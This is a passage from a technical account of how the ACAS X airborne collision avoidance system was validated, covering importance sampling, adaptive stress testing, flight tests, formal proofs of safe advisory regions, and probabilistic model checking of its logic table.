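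Importance sampling reduces the number further by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 has paths that nearly cross, 1 per cent of these end in an NMAC, and no other encounters do. The true probability is one in 100,000, and plain sampling needs 10 million encounters for a 10 per cent error. If half of the generated encounters have nearly crossing paths, these are 500 times too common, so each NMAC counts as 1/500 of one. The estimate is still correct on average, and 20,000 encounters now give the same precision.

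The danger is a kind of failure that the analysts did not expect. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the other encounters also ends in an NMAC. Nearly all encounters belong to this group, so the true risk doubles. But only 10,000 of the 20,000 simulated encounters come from this group, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them ends in an NMAC. The analysts would then report about half the true risk, with an apparently small error.

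Katz and colleagues mention the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to choose the dangerous encounters. The computer generates a batch of encounters, selects those that came closest to failure, and adjusts the sampling probabilities to make similar encounters more common. Each adjustment minimises cross-entropy, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The computer repeats this until failures are frequent, then estimates the risk with the usual weights. The method removes some guesswork but can still concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another.

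### Fifteen months of tuning

The designers had to judge ACAS X on more than its risk ratio. Holland and colleagues describe a fifteen-month effort, ending with the logic for a flight test in August 2013, in which the team produced nine versions of the table and compared each with TCAS on safety, disruption to traffic and acceptability to pilots. The team measured disruption mainly by the number of alerts, particularly those telling a pilot to climb or descend. For acceptability, it counted reversals, which can confuse pilots, and altitude crossings, in which the advice sends an aircraft through the intruder's altitude. Pilots are reluctant to follow crossing advice even when it is the safest option.

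To assess safety, the team used millions of encounters from the US model. To assess alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that an FAA monitoring programme called TRAMS had recorded in 21 busy terminal areas. More than 80 per cent of the TCAS advisories in these data occurred during normal operations. About half came from aircraft passing with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet, one of them flying under visual rules.

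All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but the first was unusable, with nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS and 54 per cent more altitude crossings. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The optimiser produced this behaviour because the penalty for a reversal was small compared with the penalty for an NMAC. In the published prototype, a simulated pilot is also as likely to follow a tenth reversal as a first, so someone had to review the results and judge that no real crew would behave like that.

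The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any later one infinite. They also raised the general penalty for alerting and added another that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised rate. As a result, the table began to replace climbs and descents with instructions to level off. Engineers examined hundreds of encounters by hand to check such changes.

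The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48 per cent, 59 per cent lower than the 3.60 per cent for TCAS. Holland and colleagues separate unresolved NMACs, which would have happened anyway, from induced ones, which the system's own advice caused. Induced NMACs fell by half, but unresolved ones fell by more, so the induced share of the remaining risk rose from 45 per cent with TCAS to about 55 per cent with ACAS X. Altitude crossings fell by 53 per cent. The paper's text gives a 50 per cent reduction in alerts and 68 per cent in reversals, but its summary table gives 59 and 65. Strengthened advisories rose by 6 per cent, because ACAS X starts with the mildest advice that should be safe and sometimes has to strengthen it.

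The speed of this work is one argument for the table, but comparing it with the nearly six years spent on TCAS version 7.1 makes ACAS X look somewhat faster than it was. The TCAS period included validation, which for ACAS X continued for another five years.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for a later version, taken from results that the FAA presented to RTCA, the US standards body, in 2018. In the table, LLCEM is the US encounter model from Lincoln Laboratory, and SAVAL and SA01 are two other sets of simulated encounters.

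| Measure | Encounters | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability, LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| NMAC probability, SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| NMAC probability, SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft, TRAMS | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts at 500 ft separation, TRAMS | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
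| Altitude crossings, TRAMS | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals, TRAMS | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The safety gains are unlikely to be due to chance. If every LLCEM encounter is weighted equally, the figures correspond to about 1,300 NMACs with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS X, each uncertain by about 3 per cent. The differences between datasets are much larger than this uncertainty. The reduction is 17 per cent in one set and 54 per cent in another, where NMACs are nearly 200 times as common as in the US model. How much safer ACAS X is than TCAS therefore depends heavily on which encounters it meets.

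The gain on the US model is also much smaller than in 2013, at 20 per cent compared with 59. The advantage in reversals shrank too, while the reduction in alerts stayed at about half. Neither publication explains why the advantages shrank. The team had planned to test more varied pilot behaviour and non-US traffic after 2013, and meeting those demands may have reduced the earlier gains, or the two studies may have set up their simulations differently.

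The alert figures are biased towards ACAS X. The monitoring programme records encounters in which TCAS issued an advisory, so replaying them can show which of those alerts ACAS X would avoid, but can hardly show alerts that only ACAS X would issue. The reduction is still large enough to matter, but finding new nuisance alerts would require other kinds of traffic data or real flights.

### Searching for the most likely failure

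An average over millions of encounters gives little information about how the remaining failures happen. Lee and colleagues, who were part of the ACAS X validation team, searched for these failures directly with a method called adaptive stress testing. A program controls the random events in a simulated encounter and looks for the most probable sequence that leads to an NMAC. The probability matters because almost any system fails if the other aircraft behaves absurdly enough.

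The program's reward has three parts:

- At every step before the end, it receives log *p*(*x* | *s*), the logarithm of the probability of that step's random manoeuvres *x* in state *s*.
- If the encounter ends in an NMAC, it receives a fixed reward.
- If the encounter ends without one, it loses an amount equal to the aircraft's smallest distance from each other, so that a near miss scores better than a wide one.

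Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If one route to an NMAC needs one manoeuvre with probability 0.0001, and another needs three manoeuvres with probability 0.1 each, the natural logarithms add up to −9.2 and −6.9. The program ranks the second route higher because it is ten times as likely.

The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled software, so the researchers could not see or reset their internal state. Instead, they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Each seed determines the random values the generator produces, so replaying a sequence of seeds recreates the same encounter exactly. The program explores these sequences by Monte Carlo tree search. At each step it either tries a new seed or repeats an earlier one, favouring seeds that led to high rewards and those it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new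 sequence, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and uses the result to update the score of every choice along the way. The number of seeds it may try at any point in a sequence grows with the number of visits to that point, to about 25 after 100 visits. The two-aircraft tests used 2,000 such runs for each starting situation.

The search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 starting situations drawn from the US model. This is not a failure rate, since the program was trying to cause failures. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the same computing time.

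In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. One aircraft received an instruction to climb, but had dropped below the intruder by the time its pilot acted, and climbed into it. Other failures involved fast turns combined with steep descents, or a pilot who first manoeuvred against the advisory and then obeyed it, although ACAS X resolved most cases of that kind. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. Alerting earlier could reduce that last risk, but would also produce more alerts for aircraft passing safely at a similar distance.

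The most serious finding came from three-aircraft encounters, where 25 of 100 searches ended in an NMAC. ACAS X coordinates in pairs, so an aircraft that meets two others can receive contradictory messages. It then stays level, and the others move around it. In rare cases all three received contradictory messages, followed the same vertical instruction and converged. The development team already knew about this problem, which TCAS shares, and Lee and colleagues report that both teams were working on it. The fault is in the messages between aircraft, so checking the table alone would not have found it.

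The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the program when only one system failed. They searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths for each. ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded in 28 paths from 10 starting situations. In the reverse test, TCAS failed where ACAS X succeeded in 39 paths from 22 starting situations. Many of the paths are probably variants of one another, so the number of starting situations is the better measure, and it favours ACAS X by about two to one.

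TCAS sometimes failed because it changed its advice just as the aircraft crossed, and the pilots' delay in responding turned each change into another crossing. ACAS X tended to fail because it alerted late. In one such case, an intruder was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS resolved the encounter because it had alerted earlier. ACAS X issues half as many alerts because it waits for more information, but when an intruder is moving this fast, waiting sometimes leaves too little time to escape.

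Every test had simplifications. The sensors were free of noise, and apart from the delay, the simulated pilots followed each advisory perfectly. When a search found no failure, the researchers could not tell whether none existed or the program had missed one.

### Flight tests

During development, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major series of flight tests, according to Katz and colleagues. Holland and colleagues had planned the first series, at the FAA's technical centre in New Jersey, to include encounters with TCAS aircraft, multiple intruders and closely spaced parallel approaches. The team used the flights to correct and validate the simulation tools, collect pilots' opinions of the alerts, and identify several performance problems to fix.

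The flights provide very little evidence about the risk of an NMAC. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample and none had ended in an NMAC, they would only have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability was below about 1 per cent. The estimate from the simulations was 0.017 per cent. The sample was not random, because the crews had to stay safely apart throughout. The flights helped indirectly, by providing a check on the simulator used to estimate the risk.

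The team then flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months in ordinary, unscripted traffic to find out whether its alerts were acceptable in practice. This operational evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and adjustments to the tracking software. Both are separate from the choice of a resolution advisory, so the problems found were mainly outside the optimised table. In March 2017, the team presented its final report to the standards committee, which also reviewed the simulation results.

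### The limits of the encounter model

The main objection to this evidence is that a simulated risk ratio is only as good as the encounter model behind it. In their report on the US model, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues warn that it represents nine months of almost exclusively manned traffic from 2007 and 2008, and that it would need adjusting for unmanned aircraft if these turn and climb at different rates or if controllers treat them differently. Traffic also changes over time, and Lincoln Laboratory issued version 2.0 of the model in May 2018, as Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* records, a decade after the first version and only four months before RTCA accepted ACAS X.

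The US model contains only encounters between two aircraft, because these are by far the most common, so no number of samples from it could have revealed the three-aircraft coordination failure. Lee and colleagues found that failure by placing aircraft on a circle and pointing them all at its centre. Even within the model, simulation gives no guarantee about cases that were not sampled, which is why other researchers attempted formal proofs that cover every case under stated assumptions.

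Katz and colleagues present validation as a continuing cycle. TCAS and ACAS X both broadcast a message whenever they issue a resolution advisory. Regulators, airlines and research organisations collect these messages, along with radar data on the surrounding traffic, and look for problems that call for a change in the logic, the procedures or the training. Monitoring of TCAS had already identified the normal manoeuvres that caused most of its unnecessary alerts, and the ACAS X team used the recordings of those manoeuvres to tune the new table. If monitoring finds a fault in ACAS X, engineers can change the penalties and recompute the table, but they still have to validate the new version.

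Monitoring is much better at finding unnecessary alerts than missing ones, because a system that fails to alert broadcasts no advisory. It also cannot measure collision risk directly. With about 75 million jet flight hours a year and one collision per 650 million hours, there would be roughly one collision every nine years on average, so it would take decades to tell from accidents alone whether ACAS X was 20 per cent safer than TCAS or no safer.

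## Checking every entry of the table against a proof, 2013 to 2021

In 2013 a group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory became the independent verification and validation team for ACAS X. With FAA funding, the group and computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University set out to prove where the table's advisories are safe.

According to Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, ACAS X had no precisely stated requirements to prove, only the informal aim of improving on TCAS in safety and alerting. That aim concerns averages over many encounters, so it cannot be used to check whether a single entry in the table is right. The team instead chose a property that applies to each entry separately, which is that no NMAC will happen if the pilot follows the advisory.

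The team also had to work around the table, which was far too large and irregular to load into a theorem prover. Jeannin and colleagues note that each cutpoint may hold an arbitrarily different entry, so a result at one point cannot be extended to others by symmetry. The team therefore began with the way aircraft move, used it to work out where each advisory is safe, and proved that result. Only then did it compare the result with the advice in the table.

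### Where a climb is safe

In one example, an ownship in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. An intruder, also level, approaches head-on at a closing speed of 500 feet per second. The ownship's pilot responds at once with the smallest acceleration that counts as compliance, a quarter of g, or 8.05 feet per second squared.

The ownship takes 3.1 seconds to reach the advised climb rate of 25 feet per second, which leaves it 39 feet lower than if it had climbed at that rate from the start. If the intruder is 10,000 feet away, it comes within 500 feet horizontally after 19 seconds, when the ownship has climbed 25 × 19 − 39 = 436 feet. The ownship has to be more than 100 feet above the intruder by then, so the advisory is safe if the intruder started less than about 336 feet above it. The vertical gap only grows after that. If the intruder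 is 2,500 feet away, the ownship has four seconds and climbs 61 feet, so the same advisory is safe only if the intruder started more than about 39 feet below it.

The general condition for this case is

*h* < (*u* / *c*)(*r* − 500) − (*u* − *v*)² / (2*a*) − 100

where *h* is the intruder's height above the ownship, *r* the distance between them, *c* the closing speed, *a* the pilot's acceleration, *v* the ownship's present climb rate and *u* the advised one. Both climb rates are relative to the intruder. If the intruder is also climbing at 25 feet per second, *u* becomes 0 and *v* becomes −25, and the advisory is safe only if the intruder starts at least 139 feet below, even at 10,000 feet.

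The formula holds when the ownship can reach the advised rate before the intruder arrives, which here means a distance of more than about 2,050 feet. At shorter distances, the ownship is still on the curved part of its path when the intruder arrives, and other inequalities apply. The formula and these inequalities together define the advisory's safe region. For a climb advisory, the region never extends above the ownship's path, because the pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires.

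A slow pilot shrinks the region a great deal. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allow the ownship to accelerate in any vertical direction during the delay, up to a fixed limit. The worst case for a climb is therefore a pilot who first pushes the aircraft downwards. With a limit of a third of g and a delay of three seconds, their formulas give these results for the same encounter:

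| Distance to intruder | Time until within 500 ft | Safe with immediate response if intruder is | Safe with 3-second delay if intruder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ft | 19 s | less than 336 ft above | less than 48 ft above |
| 5,000 ft | 9 s | less than 86 ft above | at least 197 ft below |
| 2,500 ft | 4 s | at least 39 ft below | at least 209 ft below |

Most aircraft do not meet head-on, but as long as both fly straight, the intruder moves along a straight line relative to the ownship. If that line passes more than 500 feet to the side, no NMAC is possible. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a radius smaller than 500 feet. A line that passes 300 feet to the side, for example, gives a radius of √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet. This reduces the problem from three dimensions to two, and the team proved that the reduction is exact.

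### From one path to every path

The arithmetic above follows a single path, the slowest climb that still counts as compliance. Real pilots climb faster, ease off and pull up again. To cover all of them, the team wrote the encounter as a hybrid program, a short program that combines discrete decisions with differential equations for continuous motion. It repeats the following steps any number of times:

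- ACAS X keeps its current advisory or picks a new one, but it may pick only an advisory whose safe region contains the intruder.
- The pilot picks any vertical acceleration.
- The aircraft move, with the distance shrinking at the closing speed and the height difference changing at the relative vertical rate. This continues only while the pilot complies, which means that the ownship either has reached the advised rate or is accelerating towards it at a quarter of g or more.

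According to the theorem, if the intruder starts in the safe region of the first advisory, no run of this program brings the two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The team proved it in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems developed at Carnegie Mellon.

The central idea in such a proof is an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves. Here the invariant is that the intruder is in the safe region. As long as the pilot complies, an intruder in the region stays there, and no point in the region lies within NMAC distance of the ownship. One check of the intruder's present position therefore rules out an NMAC at every later moment, along any of the infinitely many possible paths.

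The team needed two versions of the region. The first, more natural definition says that at every future time the intruder is either far enough to the side or far enough below. It suits the proof, but a computer cannot test every future time at billions of cutpoints. The second consists of plain inequalities like the one above, which the team derived by hand from the geometry and then proved equivalent to the first. They had initially tried to prove safety directly from the inequalities and found it much harder. In the 2016 work, most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic with up to 18 variables so that the prover could handle it. The difficulty of the proof depends on how many variables describe the motion, not on how many entries the table has.

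When ACAS X issues no advisory, the pilot is free to manoeuvre, so the team needed a separate rule for that case. Issuing no advisory counts as safe if ACAS X could still issue a safe advisory one second later, even if the pilot accelerated up or down at a third of g during that second.

### 648 billion comparisons

The regions depend on how the aircraft move, not on any particular table, so the team could reuse them for each new version. Researchers later applied them to neural networks. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues compared the regions with run 13 of the table. At every cutpoint, a program looked up the table's top-ranked advisory and tested whether the intruder lay in that advisory's safe region.

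With tau left out, the grid has seven variables, six of them numerical and one for the advisory state, and they combine into 648,591,384,375 cutpoints. (The 2015 paper gives 187 angles and 37 closing speeds. The list of grid values in the 2016 paper shows that it is the other way round, but the total is the same.)

| Assumed pilot response | Safe or unresolvable cutpoints | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
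| After 3 seconds | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Immediate | 633.0 billion (97.6%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

A counterexample is a cutpoint where the table's advisory fails the test but another advisory passes. An unresolvable cutpoint is one where every advisory fails, for instance because the aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and two seconds apart. Grouping unresolvable cutpoints with the safe ones makes sense when judging the table, because no other entry would have passed. But the 97.7 per cent then includes unresolvable cutpoints, so it is not the share of situations in which the advice is provably safe.

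The 2016 paper counts unresolvable points, where no advisory passes, separately from counterexamples. For states in which no advisory was on display, with a three-second pilot delay and accelerations of up to a third of g, Jeannin and colleagues found 14.95 billion counterexamples and 11.59 billion unresolvable points. With an immediate response, they found 15.43 billion and 10.42 billion. This helps to explain why a slower pilot produces fewer counterexamples. A delay removes some of the alternatives that would have passed, so some counterexamples become unresolvable points. A lower count of counterexamples therefore does not necessarily mean a safer situation.

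Failing the test does not mean that a collision will follow, either. Suppose the aircraft are exactly 500 feet apart horizontally and flying away from each other, with the intruder well over 100 feet above the ownship. A climb advisory fails the test, although an NMAC would require the ownship to accelerate infinitely fast. The team proved that its conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary.

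The percentages also count grid points rather than encounters. The designers placed cutpoints close together where danger is greatest, every 50 feet for altitude differences of up to 400 feet, and included vertical rates of 10,000 feet per minute that airliners hardly ever reach. Every point counts equally, however often aircraft pass through it, so 2.3 per cent is not the probability that ACAS X gives poor advice.

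### What the counterexamples looked like

In one counterexample from 2015, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart, head-on, and closing at 180 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the ownship would climb past the intruder's altitude early and be about 1,000 feet above it when they passed. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 155 feet. Over the 22 seconds before the aircraft meet, the intruder descends about 1,110 feet, to 89 feet above the ownship's starting altitude. They pass 67 feet apart vertically, so the advisory causes an NMAC.

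The researchers inspected the table and traced the fault mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The designers then began to improve those estimates.

It is less clear that simulation would have missed the fault. The 2016 paper describes a very similar "do not climb" case, and Jeannin and colleagues say the ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour by simulation and was correcting it. But Kouskoulas and colleagues credit the formal analysis with finding hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions that standard simulation and testing had missed in early versions. Both statements can be true, since simulation might catch one instance of a fault and miss most others.

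In a second counterexample, the table issues no advisory when the intruder is 1,000 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The aircraft are 150 feet apart horizontally and drifting past each other at 20 feet per second. In the worst case, the ownship climbs for a second, then receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The intruder is descending twice as fast and catches up about half a minute later. It is then 99.84 feet above the ownship and 484 feet away horizontally, which is an NMAC by a few inches. The aircraft would have stayed clear if the table had advised a descent immediately and the pilot had responded at once.

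This counterexample holds only if ACAS X never changes its advice after that first descent, but the system would have had half a minute to strengthen it. The designers told the researchers that many of their counterexamples were false alarms for this reason. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, or none, because it can change its advice later and is designed to avoid disturbing the crew.

The researchers therefore defined a weaker property for the 2016 paper. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. To test this, they calculated the highest and lowest positions the ownship could reach by the time a second advisory takes effect. They then checked whether the strongest advisory in the same direction would work from the worst position on one side, or a full reversal from the worst position on the other.

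This cut the number of counterexamples from billions to hundreds of millions. There were 278 million when the pilot took three seconds to respond, the second advisory took effect after five seconds, and accelerations reached a third of g. Across 16 combinations of delay and acceleration, the number ranged from 32 million to 899 million. In the same three-second case, another 12.3 billion states, or 1.9 per cent of the grid, had no safeable advisory.

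The remaining counterexamples are more worrying because ACAS X may not be able to recover from them. In one, the intruder is 300 feet above the ownship and 1,500 feet away, closing at only 90 feet per second. The ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the intruder at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. But the strongest descent ACAS X can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, which is slower than the intruder's, and by the time a reversal takes effect it is too late to climb past the intruder. An initial advisory not to descend, or to climb, would have worked. The team turned such counterexamples into short test encounters and gave them to the designers.

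### How large a table could anyone check this way?

Each comparison is a table lookup followed by some arithmetic. Assuming, optimistically, that one processor core could do 10 million comparisons a second, it would finish run 13 in about 18 hours.

The real computation was slower. Jeannin and colleagues used a cluster of 480 cores for about eight days. If that time covered all 16 combinations of delay and acceleration, each took about 5,800 core-hours, or roughly 31,000 cutpoints per core per second. The program had to do more than evaluate one inequality, since it also searched for alternative advisories whenever the table's choice failed. The following estimates use both speeds:

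| Grid | Cutpoints | Time on one core at 10 million per second | Time on one core at 31,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 13 | 6.5 × 10¹¹ | 18 hours | 8 months |
| Six numerical variables at twice the resolution | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 48 days | 42 years |
| Run 13 with a second intruder | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 million years | 520 million years |

Doubling the resolution of the six numerical variables multiplies the work by 2⁶ = 64. At the slower speed, the cluster would need about a month for each combination, which is inconvenient but possible. A second intruder would add its own distance, angle, closing speed, altitude and vertical rate, multiplying the grid by 786 million, which no plausible improvement in the program would offset.

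The limit therefore depends much more on the number of variables than on the fineness of the grid. In *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems*, Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues give the example of a system with seven variables and 1,000 possible values for each, which has 10²¹ cases, too many to test. Run 13 also has seven variables, but they average about 50 values each, which leaves few enough cases to test them all.

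Even at run 13's size, the check takes little computation only because the theorem already accounts for what happens next. Simulating one encounter from each cutpoint instead, at the 2011 prototype's speed of a million encounters in ten minutes, would have taken one processor about 12 years. It would also have produced a single possible future for each point, while the theorem covers every future that its assumptions allow. Checking every entry of a table is useful to the extent that there is a correct, quick test for each entry.

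In 2017, Kouskoulas and colleagues gave a much larger size for the table, over 28 × 10¹² states, without explaining how they calculated it. They most likely counted tau as a separate variable. Multiplying the sizes of run 13's two sub-tables gives 26.6 × 10¹², which includes the 41 values of tau that the 2015 figure leaves out. The remaining difference of about 5 per cent may come from changes between run 13 and run 15, the version the 2017 paper evaluates.

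### What lay outside the comparison

The 2016 paper describes the comparison as a thorough test of the logic tables, not a verification. One reason is that aircraft are almost never exactly at a cutpoint, and interpolation can produce advice that appears at none of the neighbouring points. Suppose that the costs at two adjacent cutpoints are 0 and 10 for a climb, 10 and 0 for a descent, and 4 and 4 for no advisory. A climb has the lowest cost at the first cutpoint and a descent at the second. Halfway between them the costs are 5, 5 and 4, so ACAS X issues no advisory, and checking the two cutpoints would not test that result.

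If the same advisory is best at every corner of a grid cell, it is also best everywhere inside, so only cells whose corners have different best advisories are difficult. Jeannin and colleagues proposed to handle these with a series of simple optimisation problems. They would use each one to try to show that no unsafe advisory can have the lowest cost anywhere in the cell. If that failed, they would split the cell into smaller ones and check again. In 2016 this was still future work.

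The comparison also excluded the online costs, partly because including them would have increased the computation by several orders of magnitude. It left out the special level-off advisory that ACAS X issues when several intruders are close. It assumed that the ownship knew both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, and that the intruder flew in a straight line and had no collision avoidance system. The comparison therefore did not cover many of the situations in which the three-aircraft failures and the tracker problems arose during validation.

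The straight-line assumption can make the test too strict as well as too lenient. An aircraft that is climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off than to continue, and the table's probabilities account for this. Some advice that looks wrong for two aircraft flying straight may therefore be reasonable given what pilots usually do.

### Turning aircraft and coordinated advice

The 2017 work removed several of these restrictions. Its method first finds the time intervals in which the aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other horizontally. In the paper's example of two circling aircraft, these run from 11.2 to 20.7 seconds and from 43.5 to 53.0 seconds. The method then calculates the highest and lowest altitude each aircraft could reach at every moment, given its possible accelerations. The encounter is safe if the two altitude bands stay at least 100 feet apart throughout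 each interval.

The edges of the bands are straight lines and parabolas, so the test checks whether certain quadratic expressions stay positive over an interval. Each aircraft can carry out a sequence of manoeuvres, and the intruder's starting altitude can be a range instead of a single value, which allows for some sensor error. The team proved the method in Coq, a general-purpose theorem prover, partly because no version of KeYmaera with scripting was available at the time. They had to build up the basic facts about vertical motion themselves, but Coq let them reason about turns, which involve trigonometric functions.

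For ACAS X itself, they kept the horizontal motion straight and examined coordinated encounters, in which both aircraft carry the system. They collected the advice a prototype gave each aircraft at 589,560 selected state points. At 29,295 of these, the advice was not safeable, although a different pair of advisories would have been. They then ran these cases through the full ACAS X simulation, which can change its advice later in the encounter, and 3,301 ended in an NMAC.

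In all 3,301 cases, the aircraft were closing slowly, at between 10 and 200 feet per second. In one, both were descending on nearly parallel courses, the intruder at 8,500 feet per minute and the ownship at 2,500. ACAS X told the ownship not to descend and the intruder to maintain its vertical speed, and they came within 16 feet of each other vertically. Swapping the two instructions would have kept them apart.

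At a closing speed of 100 feet per second, two aircraft can stay within 500 feet horizontally for ten seconds. The table's model treats the loss of horizontal separation almost as a single moment, and the 2011 prototype allowed only five more seconds for aircraft that stay close. Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that there was an important flaw in the system's assumptions about how long aircraft stay horizontally close, and reported that the designers were addressing it for the final version. The flaw came from the small model used to produce the table, so even a perfectly accurate solution of that model would have had it.

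The team had also given up on proving the whole table safe. The first comprehensive run took nearly a month to set up and complete, and returned so many examples of unsafe advice that the researchers struggled to characterise them. The designers were not going to resolve some of these counterexamples, because they were balancing safety in some situations against unnecessary alerts in others. The researchers therefore concentrated on proving which areas were safe or dangerous and describing the trade-off.

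### Using the proof as a guard

A proof that identifies bad advice can also help to replace it. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues suggested three ways to do so. The designers could add a very high penalty for unsafe advisories when computing the table, check the final advisory in flight and replace it if necessary, or add the safe regions to the online costs.

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues tried the third on run 14 in May 2016. Each second, their safety controller uses the proved conditions to check whether a safe escape will still exist one second later. If so, it does not intervene. If an escape can be guaranteed now but not a second later, it changes the costs so that ACAS X chooses that escape. If no escape can be guaranteed, it favours the advisory with the largest guaranteed vertical gap.

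The researchers tested the controller on 12,109 difficult encounters, built from situations in which run 14's advice allowed an NMAC although safe advice existed. ACAS X alone had an NMAC in about 90 per cent of them. When sensor errors stayed within the limits that the proof assumed, the controller eliminated NMACs. When errors exceeded those limits, ACAS X with the controller had an NMAC in about 45 per cent of the encounters. The controller did even better without ACAS X's table, and needed much less code and memory.

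The larger errors were realistic. In one simulated encounter, the tracker's estimate of the horizontal distance jumped from 50 to 800 feet within seconds while the true distance was falling from 600 to 500. These observations led to a more stable tracker in later versions of ACAS X. The formal analysis also led to specific repairs for the timing and slow-closing faults, but the tracker repair was outside the table.

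The benefit was small in ordinary traffic. On 500,000 encounters from the US encounter model, the controller lowered the probability of an NMAC by 3.6 per cent, from 0.0169 to 0.0163 per cent. If the standard deviations in the paper describe the uncertainty of these estimates, the difference is less than twice their combined uncertainty and could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the small effect to the encounter model, which contains very few of the dangerous situations they had built. Their results do not show how often such situations occur in real traffic, and they call for further evaluation of safety and suitability before anyone uses the approach.

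### Proofs against an intruder that manoeuvres

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer model the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The ownship must be able to avoid an NMAC whatever the intruder does within its limits, though the intruder need not be hostile. They verified the results in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera.

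In the version with vertical manoeuvres, the ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration first, and the intruder can then change its own any number of times, up to a limit *c*. The pilot has to choose without knowing what the intruder will do, because ACAS X estimates an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The winning strategy is to accelerate harder than the advisory requires by the amount *c*. The relative motion is then at least as favourable as against an intruder that flies straight, so the old formula for the safe region still applies unchanged. Other models in the paper allow the intruder to change the horizontal closing speed or let ACAS X issue later advisories.

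For this protection against an intruder that can accelerate at a quarter of g, the ownship must be able to accelerate at half of g, twice what the advisory assumes. Once the ownship has reached the required relative climb rate, it must continue to match the intruder's worst possible acceleration. If the intruder accelerates upwards at an eighth of g for 20 seconds, the ownship would have to add about 4,800 feet per minute to its climb rate, while the strongest climb that ACAS X advises is 2,500 feet per minute.

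The theorem's guarantee also differs from that of the 2015 version, in which every response that complies with the advisory avoids an NMAC. In the game, the pilot is guaranteed only at least one response that avoids one, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot who does not pay attention can still fail. An advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more does not specify how hard the crew must accelerate to win.

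## Model checking, and the difficulty of partial observation, 2014 to 2017

The safe-region proofs cover every path the aircraft could follow, however unlikely, whereas the designers of ACAS X weighed outcomes by their probability. To judge the table on those terms, an analyst needs the probability of an NMAC from each state, accounting for every decision the system will make later in the encounter. Probabilistic model checking calculates this without random sampling if the model is small enough for a computer to examine every state.

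### Turning the table into a chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. A finished table settles it by assigning an advisory to every state, so each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. The table and the aircraft model then form a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no decisions left to make. Let *P*ₖ(*s*) be the probability that an encounter in state *s* with *k* seconds left ends in an NMAC, and let πₖ(*s*) be the table's advisory for that state. *P*₀(*s*) is 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise, and

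*P*ₖ(*s*) = Σ *T*(*s*, πₖ(*s*), *s*′) *P*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

This is the recurrence that produced the table, without the penalties and the minimum. The eight-second calculation for the 2011 prototype was of this kind. For the toy system with three positions, in which the best policy is to advise a climb only when one second is left and the aircraft are level, it gives these results:

| Seconds left | Ownship's position | Advisory | Collision probability | Collision probability without the system |
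|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Level | Climb | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Above | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Below | None | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Level | None | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Above | None | 0.11 | 0.15 |

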